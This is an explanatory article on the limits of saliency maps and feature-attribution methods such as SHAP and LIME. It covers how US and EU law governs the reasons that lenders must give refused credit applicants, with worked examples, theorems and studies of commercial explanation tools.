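Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but on average its overlap was 24 per cent worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29 per cent worse. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76 per cent. The maps were worst for small and irregularly shaped findings, which fits the coarse grid from which Grad-CAM builds them. Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). Arun and colleagues had earlier tested eight methods on X-rays for pneumonia and pneumothorax (air around the lung). According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, they also concluded that the maps needed more scrutiny before use in medical imaging.

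A low score against the radiologists' outlines doesn't show whether the map or the model is at fault. The network in the 2022 study was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet the map's hottest point landed on the device in only 36 per cent of films. The network may identify these patients by something else in the film, in which case the map is faithful, or it may use the device and the map misses it.

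Results vary widely across other studies of Grad-CAM. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 maps of three-dimensional scans and found that 37 marked the right slice and none marked the core of the lesion. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines on 912 images. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* reports an overlap of 0.08. If the two regions are the same size, about 15 per cent of each lies inside the other. The paper nevertheless presents its maps as "compelling evidence" that the model learned real signs of disease.

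Clinicians rated the chest X-ray maps in *PulmoX-Net* 4.39 out of 5 on average for plausibility, but all 100 maps they reviewed were for X-rays the model had classified correctly. The study therefore didn't test how plausible the maps seem when the model is wrong, which is when a doctor most needs a warning.

### Applicants who do not exist

Feature attributions can go wrong because the method uses the model's scores for kinds of people who never apply. In the earlier loan example, late payments and high debt always occurred together. Interventional SHAP attributed 22 points to the late payment and 14 to the debt, based partly on the model's scores for people with only one of these problems, which were 30 for a late payment and 20 for high debt.

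Suppose the lender swaps those two scores. Every applicant in its records gets the same score and decision as before, but the attributions swap too, to 14 for the late payment and 22 for the debt. Her debt is now the main reason for the refusal, although the model changed only in how it scores people who aren't in the lender's records.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version of this result. In their example, two features always have the same value, so all the real cases lie on the diagonal of a square. Changing the model's output elsewhere in the square can change the SHAP values without changing any real prediction. Observational SHAP avoids the artificial cases off the diagonal, but it can credit features that the model never uses.

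One remedy is to give a group of correlated features a single number. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate numbers fail even for very simple functions when just one group of features is correlated, and it proposes attributions for whole groups instead. In the loan example, the late payment and the debt together get 36 points both before and after the swap.

Rankings have a related problem when two features carry almost the same information, because retraining can shift the model's reliance from one to the other while leaving it equally accurate. A ranking is faithful if it reflects the model it explains, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it doesn't leave the two features tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can have all three properties, since a faithful ranking has to change when the model's reliance shifts. The core of the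 proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. A lender can probably give up completeness most easily, by telling the applicant that the two reasons mattered about equally.

### Similar patients, different explanations

A doctor who sees that a 43-year-old patient's age lowered the predicted risk of heart disease will expect the same for other patients of about that age. In their 2026 paper, Günther and colleagues give an example where she would be right: for most patients around 43, the SHAP value for age lies between −0.3 and −0.1. In another example, age raises the score for some of the 50 patients most similar to a given one and lowers it for others, even among patients of the same or nearly the same age.

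Another example is more worrying because the explanations look stable. The SHAP values for age rise steadily across similar patients, so the doctor would conclude that the patient's risk would be higher if he were older. But when the researchers changed only his age in the model, the predicted risk fell. This is probably because changing his age also changes the SHAP values of his other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show those. This mismatch can't happen in an additive model, which sums separate functions of each feature. Each SHAP value then depends only on its own feature, so changing that feature changes its SHAP value and the prediction by the same amount.

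Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that better methods cannot cure instability in post-hoc explanations, because it follows from approximating a complex function with a simpler one. The paper doesn't test this claim, which matters only where the model is complicated near the person in question. An unstable explanation can also be accurate, because sometimes the model itself is unstable. SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, so if the score jumps between two similar patients, at least one SHAP value has to jump as well.

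### Two methods, two answers

Explanation methods can also disagree about the same person. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradients, all approximate the model with a simpler function. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they measure the error of that approximation.

Two invented lending models show how much this can matter. Each predicts the risk of default, in per cent, from the number of credit cards alone.

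| Credit cards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 28 | 26 | 24 | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| Model B | 30 | 24 | 18 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |

An applicant has five cards, and her lender uses model B. If the reference is a person with no cards, SHAP gives her cards 20 − 30 = −10 points, so they seem to lower her risk, but the gradient at five cards is +4 points per card, so they seem to raise it. LIME can give either sign, depending on which scores its line is fitted to. A line fitted to the scores for four to six cards rises by 4 points per card, while a line fitted to the whole row with equal weights falls by 1 point per card.

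These calculations are all correct. SHAP compares her with someone who has no cards, and the gradient compares her with someone who has slightly more or fewer cards than she does. If she wants to know whether to open another card, the gradient gives the right answer here. She could not have known from the numbers alone which method to believe.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Model A would give the same applicant the same score and the same SHAP value of −10. But a sixth card would lower her risk to 18 under model A and raise it to 24 under model B. If she knows only her score and the SHAP value, she can't tell which model the lender uses or whether another card would lower her risk.

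*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. If the model could be flexible enough, someone who sees only a feature's attribution can't be sure of predicting how the model responds to a change in that feature any better than by guessing. The theorem applies to SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method that is complete and linear. Completeness, also called local accuracy, means that the attributions add up to the whole gap from the reference. Linearity means that in an additive model each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it.

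The exact statement treats the reader of the explanation as someone carrying out a test. Fix a person, a feature and a distance δ. Then take two rival accounts of what the model does as the feature moves by up to δ in either direction, for instance "the risk rises" and "the risk falls". The reader looks at the attribution and decides whether to reject the first account. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first account when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is the worst case over all the models that fit the account in question. The theorem is that

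specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature can take values more than δ above and below the person's, and the reference includes some such values on both sides. Second, the set of possible models includes some that follow either account near the person and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. As in the credit card table, the model stays the same near the person and is changed further away until the attribution takes any chosen value.

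Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average behavior, since a worst-case theorem might not describe typical models. They took one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a bell curve, and explained the prediction at x = 1. For a range of references, the attribution had the wrong sign between a quarter and a half of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables (one on credit approvals) and three of images. For each network, they tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, perhaps because those models were fairly simple, but were no better than guessing on images.

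People use SHAP to predict the effect of a change, though its defenders can fairly reply that it was meant only to divide up the gap between a prediction and a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues, for example, cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival results.

Explanations are still reliable in some cases. All these methods recover the model's behaviour if it is linear, and the gradient is reliable for a sufficiently small change. To find the effect of a larger change, the lender can enter six cards and read the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough of these queries will reveal such effects, provided the output can't change too abruptly. In their example, an X-ray has a watermark of ten pixels, and the user wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in those pixels could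 move the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 queries would detect this with a probability of over 90 per cent and never raise a false alarm.

### Simple models and complicated ones

Günther and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether an explanation reveals anything about how the model treats other cases. The answer depends on what the reader already knows. If the applicant with five cards knows that each card changes the risk by the same amount, she can work out that −10 points over five cards means −2 per card. The lender must then be using model A, so she has learned the whole model from the explanation. If, as far as she knows, the model could be any function, she has learned only the score of someone with no cards.

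To make this exact, let F be the set of models that the reader thinks possible. Some of them fit the score that she received, and fewer fit both the score and the explanation. The explanation counts as informative if the second group is strictly less flexible than the first. Günther and colleagues measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of functions can match random labels:

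Rₙ(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The xᵢ are n randomly drawn cases, and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Strictly, the maximum is a supremum. The value is high if the set contains a good match for almost any labelling. By this definition, the explanation "the model gave you 0.62 because its output was 0.62" is perfectly faithful but uninformative.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
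|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual found by a search | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a decision tree of limited depth |

A gradient can also mislead when the model looks simple. If the model is a straight line with tiny, steep wiggles, the gradient at a point describes the wiggle there and not the line. But a counterfactual is informative even about a complicated model if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because the model must then refuse everyone who is closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is. The lender would have to provide that guarantee, and the search methods used in practice don't.

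The proof for SHAP uses the fact that a person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with her. If the features are continuous, such as income measured to the penny, practically no one else shares a value with her, and a tree of unlimited depth can assign any outputs to everyone else. The argument works even for additive models built from such trees, but it does not cover yes-or-no features, whose values many applicants share.

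Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local post-hoc explanations are suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses. Their doubt goes somewhat further than the theorems. Their definition of an informative explanation only distinguishes some information from none, and they acknowledge that they can't yet say how simple a model must be for an explanation to be useful in practice. A lender's trees also have limited depth, and if the lender told applicants the limit, SHAP would become informative by this definition, though perhaps only slightly.

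### Stability checks, error margins and closer references

The most convincing remedy is to check whether the explanation holds for similar people, which can expose a bad explanation but not improve it. The 2025 paper proves that gradients become informative about a much broader class of models if the provider also guarantees that the gradients change only slightly within a stated distance of the person. The 2026 paper by Günther and colleagues proves a similar result for SHAP. In their heart disease example, they vary the age of each of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours and record how much the prediction changes. This range would appear next to the SHAP values on an "explanation card", and if it is wide, the doctor knows not to read the effect of age from the plot.

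Error margins, like those that Chugh and colleagues add to LIME, help less. They show the error from random sampling, but both sets of theorems hold even without that error. The −10 for five credit cards has no sampling error, and a reader still can't tell from it whether the model is A or B.

A better reference can help if it is close to the person. If the reference has four cards, the attribution is −2 under model A and +4 under model B, so the applicant can tell the two models apart. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply here, because it covers only references further away than the change she is asking about. This is a good reason to compare a refused applicant with the nearest accepted case, as Nair and colleagues suggested, at least when that case is close. Choosing between distant references helps less. In the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, integrated gradients generally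 did better with every feature at its minimum than with every feature at its average, but both versions were often close to random guessing.

These repairs depend on an honest provider, because a model's owner can give misleading explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many decisions and explanations outsiders would have to collect to check them for consistency.

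### The model and the world

Some researchers use explanations to learn about customers or borrowers rather than about the model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that used them to explain a model. Of these, 42 per cent drew conclusions about the data, such as what satisfies hotel guests or which smartphone features customers prefer.

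Ragodos and colleagues tested this practice on simulated data, for which they had set each feature's true effect. They made the true relationship linear, which should have been the easiest case. They trained models on the data, explained them with SHAP and LIME, and checked whether the attributions had the right signs, ranked the features correctly and picked out the most important ones. The attributions typically failed, even on the signs, and did worse as the number of features grew. They failed even when the model was accurate and the features were independent of each other.

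With SHAP, much of the trouble comes from what the number means. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, adapts a formula for simulated credit scores from Ragodos and colleagues:

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

Length of credit history is spread evenly from 0 to 50, so its average is 25. If an applicant has a history of 10, its SHAP value is 2.5 × (10 − 25) = −37.5, although a longer history raises the score. If her utilisation is average, at 0.5, its SHAP value is zero, although the formula deducts 50 points for it. Both values correctly describe how she differs from the average applicant. A researcher who reads them as each feature's effect on the score would conclude that credit history lowers it and utilisation doesn't matter.

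Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average. Here, dividing −37.5 by −15 recovers the true 2.5, but the method fails when a feature is exactly average, because the distance is zero. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models and changing some of LIME's settings also helped, but combining SHAP with LIME did not. None of these remedies removed the problem entirely.

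Li trained five kinds of model on 10,000 scores from the formula and compared their SHAP values, which seem to be absolute values averaged over applicants. Inquiries ranked first and history second in all five models, as in the formula. In two models, delinquencies wrongly ranked above utilisation, but the true values are close, at 24 and 25 respectively. The disagreement is mild on these figures, though Li presents the comparison as evidence that no single explanation can be trusted to reflect the truth. However, absolute values can't show the errors of direction that Ragodos and colleagues found.

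Ragodos and colleagues still accept using explanations to propose hypotheses about the data, as long as researchers test those hypotheses by other means. A bank that sees −37.5 next to "history" would have to check its repayment records to find out whether people with long credit histories default more often.

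## What must a lender tell a refused applicant?

A US lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant specific reasons, however complicated its model is. Lenders in the European Union have to explain more about the automated process, but usually only if the applicant asks.

### The American duty to give reasons

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. Amendments in 1976 added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave applicants a right to the lender's reasons. The U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* applies that right whenever a lender takes "adverse action", and requires the reasons to be specific. Adverse action includes refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and refusing to lend roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested. It does not include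 refusing more credit to a customer who is behind on payments.

*§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it can put the reasons in the notice or tell her that she has a right to them, in which case she has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can do all this orally. Businesses with revenues above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask in writing.

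A lender must give its principal reasons for the refusal. It cannot simply write that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or qualifying score. So if a bank refuses someone because her score is too low, it has to tell her what lowered the score.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender must name factors it actually considered or scored, and may not omit a principal one because the applicant would find it odd (the commentary's example is "age of automobile"). However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". By the same logic, a notice could list "number of credit cards" without telling her whether she has too many or too few.

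Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons to list. The CFPB lets them compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or the average for all applicants, or use any other method that gives substantially similar results. As the SHAP examples showed, the comparison group can change which factor ranks first, so two lenders using the same model could presumably give the same applicant different reasons and both comply.

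Many refusals involve both a model and a loan officer, and the reasons given must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the model rejects her outright, the reasons must be factors in the model. If she passes the model but an officer turns her down, the reasons must be things in her record that the officer reviewed. If her score falls in a grey band and an officer refuses her after further review, the notice must include reasons from both the model and the officer's review. Some lenders refuse automatically for a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, and they must name that fact.

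A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender uses a credit score in refusing an applicant. The lender must disclose the score and up to four key factors that hurt it, or five if the number of inquiries on her credit report is one of them. These factors explain the credit score but may not explain the lender's decision, so listing them does not satisfy ECOA. If the lender refused her because of the unpaid debts in her report, it has to tell her that.

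### Two circulars on complex models

None of these rules mentions machine learning. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that a lender may not base credit decisions on a model so complicated that it cannot accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB added that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is not a defence.

In a footnote, the CFPB pointed out that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". It did not say how lenders should do this. According to the circular, the notice is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to tell applicants the reasons so that they can try to improve their credit or correct a mistake.

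The following year, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with vague reasons. Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, and the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest box when the real reason is missing. If a model marks an applicant down for her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful as a reason, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because it predicts income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods he bought.

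On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The bureau explained in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that reliance on the old guidance did not justify keeping it. It did not specifically criticize either circular, and it left open the possibility of reissuing some of the guidance. The CFPB still lists both circulars as withdrawn in its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

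The duty to give reasons remained, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars only interpreted that duty and never bound lenders. Most of the 2023 circular restates rules that are still in the regulation's commentary and appendix. Losing the footnote on post-hoc explanations matters more, because the commentary on § 1002.9 contains nothing like it. The commentary still requires reasons that "accurately describe" the factors the lender considered. A lender whose explanation method picks the wrong factors is therefore probably breaking the law, although no CFPB guidance now advises lenders to check for such errors.

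Bankers still treat the duty as binding. *Compliance question of the month* (July 2026), in the American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal, advised a bank that had refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident. The applicant had a strong credit score and enough income, but the bank could not be confident that the income would continue. According to the advice, the bank could write "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" but should not write "insufficient income" or "immigration status", because neither of those was the actual reason. People made that decision, but the paragraph of Regulation B that the advice applied also covers refusals by a model.

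### What changed in July 2026

A new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026 and changed the rules on discrimination. Under the old version, a lender could discriminate unlawfully without meaning to if a neutral practice harmed one group more than others, which lawyers call disparate impact. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the CFPB removed disparate impact from the regulation because it found no basis for it in the Act's wording. Using a neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if the criterion is a proxy for a characteristic such as race and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or harm a group. The CFPB also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

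The duty to give reasons has not changed, but the reasons may now be less useful to an applicant who suspects discrimination. Suppose her notice lists "age of automobile", and people of her ethnic group tend to drive older cars. Before July 2026, these facts could have been the start of a disparate impact claim under Regulation B. Now she would need evidence of intent, which a list of factors does not provide.

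She may have other legal options. ECOA lets individuals sue, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that courts need not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. State laws in New York and Illinois still allow disparate impact claims over credit. Twenty-one state attorneys general opposed the change before the CFPB adopted it. After the final rule came out in April 2026, Greenberg Traurig wrote that legal challenges might follow.

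States are also adding rules on automated decisions. Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. California has approved rules that will require businesses to tell consumers about automated decisions in advance, let them opt out and allow appeals (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining Explainability*). These rules also start in 2027. However, California's privacy law exempts data already covered by a federal financial privacy law, so a lot of bank lending is probably exempt.

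### European data protection law

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and about the consequences. The right covers the decisions described in Article 22, which are made entirely by machine and have legal or similarly serious effects.

This left a gap when one company calculated the score and another made the lending decision. The credit agency could reply that it had decided nothing, and the lender that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The EU's Court of Justice closed most of this gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit agency (C-634/21). The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency then has to answer the applicant's questions.

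How much a lender had to tell a refused applicant was still disputed. Górski (2026) recounts in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the Advocate General, who advised the Court in the SCHUFA case, wanted applicants to get both the general weights of the factors and the reasons for their own result. A court in Amsterdam and another in Austria had thought the general weights were enough, though these may not show what decided a particular applicant's case.

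The Court of Justice considered the question again on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone provider had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of a poor score from the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. She later obtained a score from the agency showing very good credit standing, but could not find out how the agency had calculated the first one because it treated its method as a trade secret.

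The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step of the calculation would meet this test. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have led to a different result.

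Bauer and colleagues take this to mean that the Court meant a counterfactual explanation of the individual's score, similar to those Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. They also think the right could in principle extend to the model's learned parameters if these would help the person understand or contest the result. That extension is hard to reconcile with the Court's view of formulas, at least for an ordinary applicant. The Court did not specify which data an agency should vary, or by how much, so an agency could choose a true but unhelpful example, such as a change in the applicant's age.

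The Court ruled that a company cannot refuse the applicant's request just by claiming a trade secret, and that a country cannot make secrecy prevail as a general rule. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

### The new consumer credit rules

Since 20 November 2026, EU countries have had to apply Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for human intervention if the lender's assessment of her creditworthiness involved automated processing of personal data. As part of this, she can ask for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, of the logic and risks of the processing, and of its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and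 the decision.

This right applies more widely than the GDPR's. Górski points out that it applies whenever automated processing is involved, so a lender cannot avoid the duty by having an employee sign off each refusal. He finds it much less clear what the right entitles the consumer to, because "logic" could mean anything from a statement that the lender used AI to the model's full set of formulas. A lender that buys its scores from an agency may not know the logic, although the consumer's request goes to the lender.

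### Does the AI Act cover credit scoring?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

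The Act classes scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) treats it as covered by Article 86. Górski disagrees, because Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where EU law does not already provide it, and he thinks Article 18(8) of the credit directive does. Sovrano and colleagues do not discuss this exception.

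Górski seems right about ordinary consumer loans, but his conclusion is too broad. The exception applies only "to the extent that" another EU law gives the same right. The credit directive does not cover mortgages or business loans to self-employed people, yet a lender may use a high-risk system to score applicants for either. The GDPR might not help these applicants if a loan officer gave the score only modest weight. Article 86 could then give them their only right to an explanation under EU law. Bauer and colleagues suggest a similar reading, in which Article 86 is a residual safeguard for AI uses that would otherwise escape scrutiny.

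Applicants may have to wait for it. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but in July there were reports of a delay. The European Commission had proposed that the duties start by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

Sovrano and colleagues also rated ten explanation methods against Article 86, which they read as requiring explanations that are faithful, robust and short. SHAP scored highest, with 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, an average of 0.8. LIME averaged 0.4, and DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals, averaged 0.67. ChatGPT produced a first draft of the ratings, which the researchers revised throughout based on their reading of the literature. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

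That warning matters for SHAP because even exact SHAP values may not reliably show an applicant what would happen if her circumstances changed. The ranking also puts SHAP above a method that produces the kind of explanation the Court of Justice favoured in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

### Should the lender explain the model or justify the decision?

Górski argues that ranking explanation methods does not address the main problem, which is that tools such as SHAP and LIME were made for developers and applicants learn nothing they can use from the output. A lender may then comply with the letter of the law without helping anyone, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". He wants courts and regulators to read the right to an explanation broadly, so that the lender must also justify its decision.

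Górski mainly compares the lender to a judge. A judge must give reasons that others can examine, whatever first led her to the result, but she does not have to report her brain activity or passing thoughts. If she relies on an expert witness, she cannot just write that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit agency should likewise give its own reasons. These would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual terms, and connect them to the decision with an argument that the applicant and a supervisor could follow.

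Under European data protection guidelines, companies should already disclose something similar: which categories of data they used and why these were relevant, how they built the profile, and how they used it in the decision. Górski also relies on the wording of the credit directive, which requires an explanation of the "significance" and "effects" of the processing as well as its logic.

His evidence about users is more limited. It comes largely from studies in which lawyers found the output of explanation methods unfamiliar, such as passages of legal text with the influential words highlighted. Refused borrowers might react differently, though there is little reason to think they would find a list of Shapley values easier.

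The comparison with judges is also weak because a lender that writes its justification afterwards could choose respectable reasons that had nothing to do with the score, as Lipton's admissions officials did when they cited "leadership". US law guards against this by requiring lenders to disclose the factors they actually used, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* by requiring disclosure of the principles that the agency actually applied. Górski suggests that language models might one day draft justifications from the applicant's file and the output of explanation methods, but he acknowledges that they can invent facts. Even a draft with no invented facts would repeat any error in the explanation it was based on.

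Górski's case is strongest as a demand for justification in addition to technical explanations, which he does not propose to abolish. The lender would first establish which factors produced the score and then defend their use, whereas an American notice need only name the factors. The applicant could judge the lender's defence against the directive, which requires lenders to assess her on relevant and accurate information about her finances.

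It is still unclear who would check that the lender's account is true. Bauer and colleagues propose that a trusted intermediary between scoring companies and consumers produce reports explaining the scores. This would also help protect trade secrets, since the company would not have to show its model to every applicant. But someone would have to pay for the intermediary, and it would need real access to the models.

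### One refusal under four laws

The case of the loan applicant with a recent late payment and high debt shows how the laws differ. The model estimated her risk of default at 55 per cent, and the lender refuses applicants whose risk is 35 per cent or more.

| Law | When she gets an explanation | What it might contain | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B (US) | In the refusal notice, or on request | "Recent late payment; amount of debt" | Correct an error, or sue if she has evidence of discrimination |
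| GDPR | On request, if an automated score largely decided the matter | How the lender or agency used her records, and that her risk would have been 20 per cent without the late payment | Contest the decision and have a person look at it |
| Consumer credit directive (EU) | On request, if automated processing played any part | The logic and risks of the scoring, and its effect on the decision | Give her view and ask for a review |
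| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | On request, where no other EU law gives her this right | The model's role and the main elements of the decision | Use the explanation to contest the decision under other laws |

The American duty to give reasons is the narrowest of the four but also the most definite, and every refused consumer at least learns that she can have them. The GDPR also entitles her to the logic behind the score, and both it and the credit directive let her contest the decision. But she has to know that she can ask, and the courts have only begun to settle what a good answer contains. None of these laws requires the lender to tell her what change would get her accepted, or to accept her once she has made it.

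## Can a refused applicant act on the reasons given?

A refusal notice gives the reasons for a decision, but an applicant will probably read them as advice. If the notice lists "amount of debt", she will pay off some debt and apply again. Whether this works depends on how the lender chose the reasons and on what else has changed by the time she reapplies.

### From a score to a stated reason

A lender that uses a points score can find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction. Suppose an applicant needs 70 points and gets 37. The lender compares her points with those of people who only just passed, which is one of the methods in the CFPB's commentary.

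| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 15 | 35 | 20 |
| Debt | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Length of employment | 12 | 15 | 3 |

The notice would list payment history first and debt second. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that this method finds where she is furthest behind and ignores how she could most easily reach the pass mark. Her worst factor may be the hardest one to improve. The paper still makes a case for listing it, because she deserves to know what counted most against her.

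A complex model has no table of points, so lenders often use an attribution method such as SHAP to rank the features that raised the applicant's predicted risk. They then translate the top ones into standard phrases called reason codes. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports that software often does this translation, following each lender's judgment about what to disclose. A model may have hundreds or thousands of features and a notice usually has room for four reasons, so lenders group related features.

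Grouping features can change how they rank. Suppose debt adds 10 points to an applicant's risk, and separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late add 6, 5 and 4. Debt comes first if the lender ranks each feature separately, but second if the lender groups the other three as "late payments", which total 15.

Even a correct ranking can mislead an applicant about what to change. For the applicant in the loan model who has a late payment and high debt, SHAP ranks the late payment first if the reference is someone with neither problem. The notice would then list the late payment first, though she can't undo it. Clearing the debt would get her accepted, because it would remove both the debt's own points and the extra 15 points the model adds for having both problems. But if she also saw the SHAP numbers, she might subtract the debt's 17.5 points from her risk of 55 and conclude that clearing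 it wouldn't be enough.

If the lender instead compares her with an accepted applicant who also had a late payment, the notice will list only her debt, which is the reason she can do something about. But she won't learn that the late payment counted against her, or that without it the lender would have accepted her even with her current debt.

### Tests of commercial explanation tools

Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, to test whether the tools sold to lenders identify the right features. They sampled 3,000 credit card applicants from US credit bureau records for 2009 to 2017, all with a predicted default risk over 10 per cent, which they treated as a refusal. Five companies named four features behind each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four open-source tools.

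They had no correct answers to compare these with, so they used two indirect tests. In one, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four features. If the model accepts that person, something else must have mattered in the refusal. In the other, they changed the four features, generally for the better, and checked whether the model would now accept the applicant. These are the average results for the complex models, some of which had hundreds of features:

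| How the tool chose the four features | Similar applicants whom the model accepts | Refused applicants who pass after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

SHAP did well on the first test, while LIME was barely better than chance. Tools that ranked SHAP values by size and ignored the sign did worse than those that used only positive values, presumably because ignoring the sign could put a feature that had helped the applicant among the reasons for refusing her. With a simple logistic regression, the gap between SHAP and LIME was much smaller.

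On the second test, even the best tool got only 15 per cent of applicants accepted. Blattner and Spiess attribute the difference between the two tests to correlation between features. Someone who matches the applicant on four features tends to match her on dozens of related ones too, and the model refuses both people because of the whole pattern. Changing only four features barely alters that pattern.

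The researchers also asked the companies to find each applicant a realistic way to be accepted within a year, a harder task that goes beyond what current law requires. For the logistic regression, the companies suggested an average of 8 changes per applicant, and 80 per cent of applicants would have passed after making them. For the large neural network, they suggested an average of 137 changes, and only 27 per cent would have passed. With one tool, every applicant would have passed the logistic regression after making four changes, but about half of those changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real records.

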